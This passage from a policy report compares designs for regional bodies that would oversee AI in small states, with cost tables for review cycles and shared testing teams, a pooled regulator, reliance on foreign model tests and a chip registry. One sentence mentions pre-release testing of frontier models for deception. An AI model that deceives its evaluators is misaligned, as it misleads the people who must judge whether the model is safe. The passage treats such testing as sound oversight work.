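| Full evaluation every three years | 30.0 | US$7.3 million | US$367,000 |
| Short review every three years | 11.7 | US$3.0 million | US$150,000 |
| Short review, plus the body's own testing team | 21.7 | US$5.0 million | US$250,000 |
| Short review, plus a ninth of a shared testing team | 15.0 | US$3.7 million | US$183,000 |
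| Short review, plus a testing team in every member state | 211.7 | US$43.0 million | US$2.15 million |

Sharing the testers makes by far the largest difference to the cost. Shortening the cycle is expensive with full evaluations but affordable with short ones. A body in a city with lower salaries would pay less. At US$100,000 a post, the short review alone would cost about US$1.8 million a year.

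The body could save more by basing the frequency of reviews on each member's risk. In its new round, the FATF similarly gives priority to jurisdictions with higher risks, larger financial sectors or outdated assessments, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle*. If five members with large data centres had a short review every two years and the other 15 had one every six, the body would do five reviews a year instead of 6.7, and the cost would fall to about US$2.5 million.

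These figures leave out computing time, which could be a large expense if the team ran long tests on AI agents. They also leave out the officials whom governments would lend as assessors. Full evaluations every three years would need 33 to 40 assessors a year, or about two from each member. Short reviews with three assessors each would need 20 a year, or about one from each member. Even one a year is a lot for a government with no AI specialists, so the body would have to borrow people from richer countries or use its own staff.

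Nine bodies with the short review and the shared team would cost about US$33 million a year. If 5 percent of a US$1 billion global AI fund were reserved for oversight and spread over four years, it would provide US$12.5 million a year, so even this modest version would need a second source of money. If members split the full cost equally, each would owe about US$183,000 a year. The poorest would struggle to pay that, and the AI bodies would start with the same problem as the financial ones.

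### Four possible designs

The designs below can be combined, and no region has to use the same one for every member.

| Design | Best suited to | What each state still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Regional evaluator | finding gaps in law, staffing and data-centre controls | close the gaps |
| Pooled regulator | inspecting data centres, testing local uses, unusual incidents | let the shared body act and punish offenders |
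| Reliance on foreign tests | judging advanced models | check the version and test local uses |
| Reduced duties | states with little computing power | fight crime, secure its systems and report changes |

Experience in finance suggests that a regional AI evaluator would produce uneven reports. Its assessors would have less guidance than the FATF's, who can use 40 detailed requirements and decades of earlier reports. A country could lose access to chips because assessors misunderstood the technology and wrote a harsh report. The likely unevenness is a reason to start with simple yes-or-no questions and attach no penalties to the first round. Paid specialists and occasional double ratings would also help, as in finance. But an evaluator can only identify gaps, such as a lack of AI staff, and not fill them.

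A pooled regulator would do some of the regulatory work that its members can't. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors into private data centres and government offices, which many will see as a loss of sovereignty. Some will also suspect that the strongest member controls the regulator. Trager and colleagues propose leaving penalties to each state, which partly addresses these objections. They also quote Hans Blix, a former head of the nuclear inspectorate, who compared its work to lift inspection, where people trust an outside inspector's notice more than the owner's. A small state that can't inspect a data centre at all gives up little control by sharing an inspector. A state with a good regulator gives up more and may reasonably stay out, but the pool would then lose a member that could help pay for it.

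Pooling in AI should also carry little risk of the leaks that Trager and colleagues worry about, in which international inspectors learn developers' technical secrets and pass them on. That risk is serious at a frontier company, but the states most likely to use a pooled regulator have no frontier companies. Its inspectors would mostly look at customer records, chip inventories and chatbots in public services.

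Relying on others' assessments is the obvious way for states without regulatory capacity to judge advanced models, and more assessments may soon be available. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a Google proposal under which companies would submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for deception. If they shared their full results, a ministry in Fiji could learn far more about a model, and sooner, than it could from its own staff's testing.

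Depending on another country's tests is risky because that country may withhold a finding for security reasons, as the encryption warnings showed, or go easy on its own companies. Komaitis rightly argues that a government can't really decide how its people should use AI if all its evidence comes from developers or from assessments made elsewhere. But a national laboratory wouldn't end the dependence, because the model itself would still come from abroad. Using results from institutes in at least two countries would help more. A regional team could then repeat a sample of the tests and run its own in local languages.

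It would also have to check that the institute had tested the same product, which is harder than with medicines because an AI company can change a model's safeguards overnight without renaming the model. A contract should therefore require the supplier to report every significant change.

Reduced duties would spare Niue and dozens of other places most of the paperwork. A state below a computing threshold might only have to name a contact, secure its own systems, and report serious incidents and plans for any large data centre. But someone could hide a dangerous project in a state that nobody checks. The first version of the IAEA's small quantities protocol had this flaw.

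Chip sales offer a check that the IAEA lacked in 1974. Belfield suggests a registry of advanced chips and their owners, which could begin with reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If the registry listed 3,000 chips in a country that had declared none, inspectors would know where to go. The registry wouldn't catch smuggled chips or a fraud gang using rented servers, so every state would still need to help foreign police. The threshold would have to fall as training got cheaper, so the agreement should let the regional body lower it without having 20 parliaments ratify the change.
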